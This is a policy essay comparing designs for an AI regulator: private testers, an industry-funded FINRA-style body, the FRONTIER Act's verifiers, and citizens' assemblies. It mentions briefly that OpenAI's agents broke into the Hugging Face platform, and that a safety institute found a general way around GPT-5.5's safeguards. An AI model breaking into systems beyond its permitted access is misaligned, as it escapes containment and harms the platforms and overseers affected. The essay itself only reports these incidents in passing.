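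A president who wanted a particular result would have to pressure several organisations instead of one. But Freedman does not say who would pay these organisations or withdraw their accreditation. If the testing centre did it, the Commerce Secretary could threaten an organisation's business after an inconvenient finding, because the centre's leaders answer to him.

Some states have started to use private testers. In late July Illinois became the first to require annual independent audits of leading developers' safety practices, and Connecticut has created a pilot programme for verification organisations. Qualified testers may be scarce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that an independent private market for this work does not yet exist and that the government should therefore do the testing at first.

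Measuring is also hard to separate from deciding. Suppose a model helps a novice through six of the ten steps needed to make a dangerous virus. A tester can report that number, but somebody has to choose which steps to test and how much help is too much. Experts would disagree about this even if no politician were involved.

### A regulator funded by the industry

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it and must belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. The industry would fund it, a board of independent technical experts would review models, and government agencies and national laboratories would help develop the tests.

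The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes Google's version, under which companies would submit models up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to sell AI in the United States. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised Hassabis's plan, although their companies compete with his.

Three days after Hassabis published it, news emerged of the Treasury's plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan, which Trump had not yet reviewed, would give both AI developers and Wall Street firms a larger part in setting safety standards. In August a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body was circulating inside the administration but had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

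On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) took this as a warning that any federal AI agency would answer to the White House. By then he was saying that the Treasury's regulator would report to a Treasury official. The change may matter less than it would have a year earlier, because a president can now dismiss SEC commissioners too.

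Thomas, a recent law graduate who proposed a FINRA for AI in April, has worked out the details most fully. In his design:

1. Every developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to follow the body's rules. American developers would vote for some of its board members.
2. The body's technical staff would draft rules and its board would approve them. A government supervisor would have to approve them too, and could write its own rule if the body failed to act.
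3. The body's enforcement staff would test models, including those a company used only internally. A model would have to pass before the company could deploy it.
4. A company that disputed a ruling could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

Independent board members would outnumber those from industry by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, and only the board could remove a member. A hostile president could still obstruct the body, because the president could dismiss the supervisor's head, and the supervisor could veto new board members, reject the budget and punish the body for failing to enforce its rules.

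Thomas expects AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year each. He concedes that Congress could in theory let a government agency pay that much, but doubts that it would.

### An office in the Commerce Department

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It grew out of their earlier draft, which would have overridden state laws on AI development. The bill would use private verifiers but leave the main decisions to a cabinet secretary. A new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

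The largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would each have to hire a licensed verifier. If the verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

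These rules would have made the June dispute more orderly. The secretary would have to give reasons, state what the company must do to get the order lifted, and justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one. The bill would also ban other federal restrictions on these grounds. But officials might still describe a future order as an ordinary export control. And the bill would not have affected Hegseth's designation, which came from a dispute over contract terms.

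Besides measuring, the verifiers would have to judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Freedman wants to leave this kind of judgement to elected institutions, but the bill would give part of it to a contractor.

The under secretary would have very little insulation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill creates the post in a single line of definitions. The Commerce Secretary would choose the under secretary without a Senate vote. The earlier draft gave the testing centre $100 million a year and the power to pay experts above the normal scale, but the July bill gives the new office neither.

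Congress had not passed the bill by the autumn. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a supporter, was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September. He also wanted new rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised to release the full text later.

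On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). It is at an earlier stage than the FRONTIER Act, which had already been introduced. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Senate Democrats are still debating how to regulate AI quickly once the new Congress meets, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

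| | Freedman | Thomas | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards? | Congress or a government agency | The private body, with its supervisor's approval | Developers, within minimums set by the under secretary |
| Who tests or assesses? | Accredited private organisations | The private body's staff | A licensed verifier, for the largest developers |
| Who can stop a model? | Elected and accountable institutions | The private body before release, the supervisor afterwards | The Commerce Secretary |
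| Who pays the testers? | Not specified | Computing providers, through a compulsory charge | The developer that hires them |
| Who controls their position? | Whoever grants accreditation | The board removes its own members | The under secretary grants their licences |

### What happens when companies choose their own auditors?

The FRONTIER Act's arrangement, in which a company hires its own verifier, has a poor record elsewhere. Credit-rating agencies took fees from the firms whose investments they rated, and their generous ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Wilf-Townsend also cites an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution.

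Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment over two years with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors, while the researchers assigned auditors to the other group at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent staff then repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more.

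Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. The factories they audited also cut pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations.

The researchers changed the auditors' selection, pay and monitoring together, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed to the improvement. An AI audit would also be harder to check than a chimney measurement, which a second person should be able to repeat with similar results. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in their Council on Foreign Relations article that there is no settled science of testing advanced AI.

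Still, the bill could easily copy part of the Gujarat reform by assigning verifiers to developers. If the under secretary chose, a president's friends might get the most lenient verifier. A lottery would prevent both the company and the government from choosing. But only a few developers and verifiers might take part, so a verifier could expect to be assigned the same company again, or hope to sell it other services. The July bill had weaker safeguards, including rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers were independent.

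Thomas would fund the regulator by charging computing providers, so that no single developer had much financial influence over it. That would help, though Google is both a leading developer and one of the largest computing providers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would go further and keep all industry money away from the people who define what "safe" means. Companies would pay only for shared testing equipment.

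### How independent could a private regulator be?

Wilf-Townsend argues that private regulators could make political interference slower and more visible, though he does not think they could or should be fully independent. An official can give an agency orders every day, but might review a private auditor's contract or licence only every few years. The law could also require a formal process before the government ended the contract, and the government could not suddenly dismiss the auditor's head by letter.

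Independent testers could also give the public a second opinion. If they had tested Fable 5 before the June order, they could have said whether its weaknesses were unusual. The government would still have to carry out national security reviews, and some of the evidence would remain secret.

The Constitution generally bars Congress from letting a private regulator force others to obey it unless public officials keep the final say. This is a serious problem after *Slaughter*, because the president will usually be able to dismiss those officials. Freedman's organisations could have considerable freedom because they would only report what they found. A body that could keep a model off the market would need much closer supervision by public officials, which would expose it to more presidential control.

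The libertarian Cato Institute thinks supervision also tends to grow. When Congress regulated stock exchanges in 1934, it let them largely run their own affairs. The SEC's chairman said the government would keep its shotgun "behind the door". But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to change the exchanges' rules. More recently, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI regulator whose decisions could cost a company billions of dollars would face similar legal challenges.

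Cato would divide the work among several small private bodies, each supervised by an existing agency. One might test for cyberattack risks under the government's cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. The agencies would make the decisions that bind companies, or review them before they took effect. A president would have no single body to capture. But the health department also directs the CDC, and the CDC's recent history suggests that the department's supervision might not be neutral or trusted.

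### Would voters prefer a private regulator?

The experiments on agencies' legitimacy compared public bodies under more or less political control, so they give no direct evidence about private ones. Other evidence suggests that industry funding would be unpopular. Some people already think that public health agencies give drug companies too much attention. The signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration and the Humans First letter distrust the AI companies, which would fund the new regulator.

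A politician could attack a FINRA for AI both as unelected and as bought by the industry. It would also be more exposed to the backlash argument than an agency, because voters who disliked its decisions could not remove its board even by electing a new president. Its best protection might be obscurity. FINRA has existed since 2007, and most Americans have probably never thought about who supervises stockbrokers. But if an AI regulator delayed a popular model or approved one that caused a disaster, journalists would report on who funds it.

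Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect distrust for another reason. A body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear would ignore public concerns such as jobs, privacy and inequality. Adding those subjects might win it more supporters, but would involve private experts in more questions that voters think politicians should decide. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Barack Obama, objects to relying on self-regulation and wants to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest.

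Freedman's plan avoids most of this problem. People angry about a halt could vote against the politicians who ordered it, so they would have less reason to turn on the testers. A president would also gain less by capturing a tester, since testers could not license anyone. The FRONTIER Act gives voters a similar remedy, because the Commerce Secretary works for an elected president. Both plans reduce the risk of backlash by leaving the power to halt AI with politicians, who can decide not to use it.

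### What makes a government act on a finding it dislikes?

A reader of Freedman's article asked in a comment why an administration would respect a measurement it disliked. Freedman argues in the article that several institutions would have the same facts, so no single office could suppress them. That would make a finding harder to hide, but a president could still choose not to act on it.

If a verifier finds that a model from a company the president favours can help someone attack a power grid, the July version of the FRONTIER Act requires the verifier to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary has no duty to act. A company could challenge an order in court, but the bill's summary describes no way to challenge a refusal to issue one. Congress would receive each order and a report every six months on how the secretary had used the power, but a warning that the secretary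 ignored might appear in neither. The bill therefore does more to stop the government from overreacting than to make it act on a warning.

In Thomas's plan, the model would stay off the market unless someone overturned the finding. The president's appointee could overturn it on appeal, but would have to make a decision and defend it in court if someone had the right to sue. This default is probably the most useful feature to copy. Congress could write a similar one into the FRONTIER Act, so that a verifier's warning briefly suspended a model unless the secretary gave written reasons for allowing it. But verifiers would then have some power to stop companies, and courts would probably insist on faster government review.

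States could also act if the federal government did not. Freedman wants Congress to help them, but the July bill would stop them from adding their own auditing or incident-reporting requirements for developers on catastrophic risks. They could still decide what the state itself buys and regulate how others deploy and use AI, for example by restricting how local businesses use the model.

Foreign testers are beyond a president's control. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, found a general method for getting around its safeguards, and published the result. But a company can respond to an embarrassing report by refusing access next time. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that developers currently grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements.

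Gadinis would rely more on outside demand, following the example of accountants, whose professional bodies set up an international committee to write accounting standards in 1973. The SEC refused to recognise its rules until the committee became more independent, and in 2001 the standard-setters separated from the industry that paid for them. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. A similar board for AI could write safety standards, and private auditors could check whether companies followed them. If hospitals, insurers and foreign governments refused to deal with developers that failed these audits, a president could not reverse all of those refusals. But that pressure works only on systems a company wants to sell. A company that kept a dangerous model for its own research would have no customers to lose, and stopping it would still take a government order.

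## Would citizens' assemblies make an insulated AI body more acceptable?

People who lose out when an AI project is stopped will want to know who agreed to the rules, no matter who gives the order. No test can settle how much risk is too much. One way to decide is to ask a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot who study a question, deliberate and make recommendations. Larger mini-publics are usually called citizens' assemblies.

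### How a mini-public works

Suppose Congress wanted a mini-public's advice on AI. An independent organiser might post invitations to 30,000 addresses picked at random. Most people would ignore them, so the organiser would hold a second lottery among those who accepted, to select about 100 people who resemble the population in age, sex, education and region. Over several weekends, the members would question experts and hear from campaigners on each side. Facilitators would lead small-group discussions and stop confident speakers from taking over. The members would then vote on recommendations and publish their reasons, and the government would say which recommendations it accepted.

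That last stage often disappoints people. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, with 99 members chosen by lot, recommended legalising abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum. But the French government rejected 53% of the proposals from its citizens' convention on climate and watered down or changed another 37%, according to figures cited in *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022). In November 2026 the European Commission welcomed a citizens' panel's ideas on protecting democracy (*Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*), but welcoming them does not commit it to carrying them out.

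### Advice, thresholds, review or veto?

Xiyue (2026) points out in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that a general belief in deliberation does not settle which AI questions an assembly should handle. An assembly could do at least four jobs for an AGI authority.

The easiest role for an assembly is advising on values, because members would need to understand the choices involved but not how to test a model. They could say whether they would accept slower medical progress in return for a lower risk of catastrophe, or whether job losses should count in a licensing decision.

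Setting risk thresholds is harder because members would have to turn those values into a rule, such as a limit on how much a model may help a novice make a dangerous virus.

A mini-public could also review the authority's record. Each year a new group could check a sample of decisions to see whether officials had kept to the thresholds and treated companies alike. The review would come too late to change a particular halt, but it would give critics somewhere to take complaints besides an election campaign.

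The most powerful role for a citizens' assembly would be a veto over the authority's decisions. In the United States this would probably be unconstitutional, since anyone who exercises significant federal power must be appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department. The public also seems not to want assemblies to have that much power. Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger asked 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland to choose between pairs of imaginary mini-publics (*Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, 2024). People were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose one that made binding decisions than one that advised elected officials. They were 5.7 points more likely to choose one in which citizens deliberated alongside politicians, officials and interest groups. Even people who distrusted politicians did not favour binding powers.

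### Do people who did not take part accept the result?

An assembly of 100 people can make an AGI authority more acceptable only if it influences the millions who did not take part. Germann and colleagues tested for such an effect in the winter of 2020–21 with 1,309 people in Ireland. They asked participants whether they supported a plan to pay every adult €200 a week, funded by higher taxes. Everyone then read that the final decision had gone against their preference. Some read that a mini-public had considered the plan first, and others read that no mini-public had been involved.

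Involving a mini-public had small effects. On a scale from 0 to 10, it raised ratings of the decision's fairness by 0.70 points (27% of a standard deviation) and willingness to accept the decision by 0.36 points (14%). Deciding by referendum instead of in parliament raised them much more, by 1.47 and 1.15 points.

The benefit depended on whether the government followed the advice. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) reports a similar experiment with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Participants read a news story about how the regional government would spend €10 million on transport. In some versions, a mini-public of 50 citizens chosen by lot had recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. The table compares these versions with a decision made without a mini-public.

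| Experiment | Measure | Advice followed | Advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germann and colleagues, scale 0 to 10 | Fairness | +0.96 | +0.45 |
| Germann and colleagues, scale 0 to 10 | Acceptance | +0.58 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Van Dijk and Lefevere, scale 1 to 7 | Fairness | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Van Dijk and Lefevere, scale 1 to 7 | Acceptance | +0.45 | −0.53 |

In Flanders, consulting citizens and then ignoring them was worse than never consulting them, and it also lowered trust in the government by about a quarter of a point. Adopting only one of the two measures seemed to do some harm too, though Van Dijk and Lefevere had made no prediction about this. The Irish experiment showed no such backlash. Irish participants had seen real assemblies get their way on some issues and not on others, so they may have expected less. Also, participants who were told that the mini-public had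 been overruled had at least read that a group of ordinary citizens agreed with them.

If the Flemish result is typical, governments often take this risk. In an OECD count of 55 mini-publics that Van Dijk and Lefevere cite, governments carried out all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in 50% and none in 10%.

### Unwelcome outcomes and distrust

Everyone in the Irish experiment was on the losing side of a decision, so its results apply directly to people who dislike an outcome. The effects were about the same whether or not participants had strong opinions or thought the issue important, which is encouraging for a subject as contentious as AI. The Flemish results are less encouraging. Among people who got the transport measures they liked least, a mini-public whose advice was followed still made the process seem fairer but no longer clearly made them more willing to accept the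 decision. An engineer who lost her job because of a halted training run might likewise agree that the rules were fair and still want the halt overturned.

In Ireland, a mini-public changed how people with low political trust reacted, but not those with high trust. This could be useful to an AGI authority, because people who distrust politicians are probably a large part of the audience for attacks on unelected experts.

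People may distrust mini-publics too. Már and Gastil (2021) found that Americans were, on average, unsure or leaned towards distrust. Trust was higher among people of colour, poorer people and the young. Explaining how the process worked did not increase trust, and in one test, telling people that the members had heard balanced partisan testimony seemed to reduce it. The safeguards that political scientists most admire may therefore not increase public trust.

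Populist voters are a more specific group than people with low trust. Jacobs, in *Deliberation is no silver bullet for the ‘problem’ of populism*, reports that populist citizens are more likely than others to support mini-publics, that those who take part are just as satisfied as other members, and that populist attitudes decline after participation. But he knew of no research on populists who only hear about a mini-public, and nearly all the populists an AGI authority had to deal with would be in that group. Their support in surveys may not mean much, because according to The Loop's *Populist attitudes as thermometers of democratic quality*, what people say about such processes in the abstract has no real connection with how they see them in practice.

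Jacobs is less hopeful about populist parties. After the French climate convention, the left-wing La France Insoumise praised the results and the right-wing Rassemblement National criticised them, each in line with its existing views. American politicians would probably treat an AI assembly the same way. If it recommended strict limits, Bannon and Sanders might both quote it, and a president who wanted faster development would call it rigged.

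In all these experiments, politicians or voters made the final decision. None tested whether a mini-public makes people more willing to accept a ruling by officials whom no politician can direct. The earlier experiments on agencies varied the agencies' independence but did not involve citizens, so the combination that matters most here, a mini-public and an independent agency, remains untested.

### What have AI assemblies changed?

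In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran the best-known attempt to give the public a say in an AI system's rules. They asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, the list of principles that Anthropic used to train its Claude models. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them through an online platform. They did not meet, hear experts or debate, so the exercise was not quite a mini-public. The resulting constitution overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's staff had written, and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility.

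Anthropic trained a small model on the public version. The model did as well as a comparison model on language and mathematics tests and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. The direct effect on the company's products was modest. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. The company had no obligation to consult the public again, and in January 2026 it published a new and much longer constitution that its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

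The Collective Intelligence Project called exercises like this alignment assemblies, and Taiwan's government took up the idea. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 people to deliberate online about fraud and false information, including advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. They supported making online platforms verify who was paying for advertisements, and that July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law requiring this. This is the clearest case of an AI-related assembly preceding a binding rule. But fraud was already a pressing issue and few voters would defend fraudsters, so the law might well have passed without the assembly.

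Belgium held a more conventional panel while it chaired the EU's council of ministers. Sixty citizens chosen by lot met over three weekends between February and April 2024 to discuss how Europe should handle AI. They met too late to shape the EU's main AI law, which the European Parliament approved in March, so they could influence only how governments carried out the law and what they did next.

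In November 2025 EPFL, a Swiss technical university, ran an assembly on AI with the University of Geneva and Demoscan (EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*). It combined a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland with four full days of meetings. The EPFL AI Center describes the panel as only as representative as those practical constraints allowed. Because universities led the assembly, no government had promised to act on its conclusions.

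Politicians have also called for assemblies that do not yet exist. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee included one among the 85 recommendations of its first report on AI (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*). It repeated the recommendation in its second report in June 2026, as its vice-chair notes in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Britain, a report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly on AI and society. Campaigners want something similar at the international level (Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI*).

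The most ambitious plan comes from the political theorist Hélène Landemore. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026) proposes an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Its independence would stop any government from steering it, but governments would not be bound to enforce its decisions.

### How Britain regulated embryo research

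A regulator's design can also include participation. The FDA's does to a limited extent, with patient representatives sitting on advisory committees. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, goes further.

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. Four years later the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine the ethics of the technique and others like it. The committee included people from outside medicine as well as doctors and scientists, and it took evidence from the public. In 1984 it recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Many politicians thought all embryo research was wrong. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give initial approval to a bill banning it, but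 the bill ran out of time. Parliament accepted the committee's approach in 1990, and the HFEA opened the following year.

The law bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the HFEA and requires that they make up less than half of its other members. The lay members make it harder to portray the authority as scientists licensing one another, although they are not a mini-public, since ministers appoint them and many are professionals such as lawyers. More importantly, Parliament set the 14-day limit itself. Opponents of the limit can blame the politicians who voted for it, and the HFEA only has to show that it applied the limit fairly.

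The HFEA has consulted the public again when science raised a question the law had not settled. In 2012 it held deliberative workshops and commissioned a representative survey on techniques that use a donor's egg to prevent some inherited diseases. It reported general support for the techniques, and in 2015 the Commons voted 382 to 128 to allow them.

In 2010 ministers planned to abolish the HFEA and give its work to other bodies, as part of a drive to reduce the number of public agencies and not because of public anger. They dropped the plan in 2013, after a consultation in which most respondents opposed it. The HFEA's survival is weak evidence that participation protects a regulator, since clinics and patients also had practical reasons to keep one they knew. The British approach was also slow, with twelve years between the first IVF birth and the law.

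### Who would notice, and who would control it?

A mini-public cannot reassure people who have never heard of it. In Goldberg and colleagues' surveys, about 40% of people in Ireland and 50% in the United States said they knew nothing about mini-publics, and fewer than one in 20 had taken part in one. In Germann and colleagues' experiment, 22% of Irish participants could not correctly say whether a mini-public had been involved, even though they had just read about one.

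Publishing the assembly members' reasons may help more than advertising the process. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, surveyed 2,992 people in Finland about a real citizens' jury on climate policy. Those who read its recommendations and the arguments for them trusted it more, while reading about how it worked made no difference to overall trust. Már and Gastil found that mini-publics could improve voters' knowledge and change their views, largely regardless of whether voters trusted the mini-publics. An AGI authority could therefore send every household a page with the assembly's main arguments, including those of the minority.

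Sponsors can steer an assembly in many ways, for example by asking how to speed up AI safely but never whether to slow it down, or by choosing the experts who speak on the first morning. Himmelroos and colleagues found that telling people university researchers had organised the jury, instead of a ministry alone, did not raise overall trust. Having a university organise the assembly is still worthwhile because it makes manipulation harder, but it will not win over the public by itself. It would help more if the law fixed the main questions in advance and let members add questions and call their own witnesses.

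An assembly could not publish evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to design a virus. Members would not need that evidence to advise on values and thresholds. They could decide how much help is too much without seeing the instructions, much as Parliament could set a 14-day limit on embryo research without running a laboratory. To review particular decisions, they would need more information, which could come from summaries that a judge or inspector with security clearance had checked against the originals. American grand juries already hear evidence in secret, but they mostly see what the prosecutor chooses to show them. A review panel that depended on the authority's own summaries would have the same weakness.

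### What if there is no time, or no mandate?

Some decisions cannot wait for several weekends of discussion. *Public compliance with difficult political decisions in times of a pandemic* (Muradova and Suiter, 2022) reports an experiment from April 2020 in which 2,088 Americans and Britons read a news item about extending a COVID-19 lockdown. Participants who read that a mini-public had been involved were no more willing to comply, and those who distrusted mini-publics may have been less willing. If people want quick action in an emergency, consulting an assembly could look like delay. An AGI authority should therefore consult citizens on its rules beforehand and leave officials to apply them when a dangerous model appears. The authority would also have to reconsider those rules every year or two, because AI is changing quickly.

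The objection about mandate is harder to answer, because nobody elects the members of a mini-public or can vote them out. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whose argument Goldberg and colleagues describe, says that other citizens have no reason to defer to these members. Members often change their minds as they deliberate, so by the end they may no longer think like the people they resemble. Someone who objects to experts because they are unelected could fairly object to a mini-public for the same reason.

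This is a good argument against a veto, but a weaker one against advice that elected politicians must then accept or reject. A referendum would give a stronger mandate, and in Ireland it did far more than a mini-public to make people accept losing. The United States has no national referendums, so a vote in Congress is the nearest substitute.

### An arrangement for an AGI authority

One workable arrangement would combine the British approach with two mini-publics:

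1. Congress would ask an assembly of about 150 people which AI risks matter most and how much risk is acceptable in return for the benefits. An independent organiser would choose the members by lot.
2. The authority's experts would turn the advice into thresholds and tests, and publish a reply to each recommendation with reasons for any they rejected.
3. Congress would vote on the thresholds. Officials would then apply them to particular models without asking the assembly again.
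4. Each year a smaller panel, also chosen by lot, would review a sample of licences and halts and report to Congress. An inspector with security clearance would check the summaries it received.

Suppose the authority then halted a training run because the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, and the company complained about unelected bureaucrats. The authority could answer that ordinary citizens had recommended the threshold, that Congress had approved it and that another group of citizens would check how officials had applied it. Critics who thought the threshold too strict could campaign to change it without trying to abolish the authority.

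This would mainly weaken step 3 of the backlash argument, in which discontent turns from the policy to the institution. It would also weaken step 2 somewhat, because elections could change the thresholds, but not reverse a particular ruling. The experiments suggest that the assembly itself would add little, perhaps half a point on a ten-point scale of acceptance. It would do nothing to stop a president who wanted the authority's powers from replacing its officials.

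The arrangement could also make the authority less acceptable. If the assembly asked for a strict limit and Congress approved a loose one after lobbying by AI companies, opponents could say that the authority had ignored the people, and the Flemish experiment suggests that many voters would mind. Congress should therefore consult the assembly only on questions where it is prepared to follow the advice.
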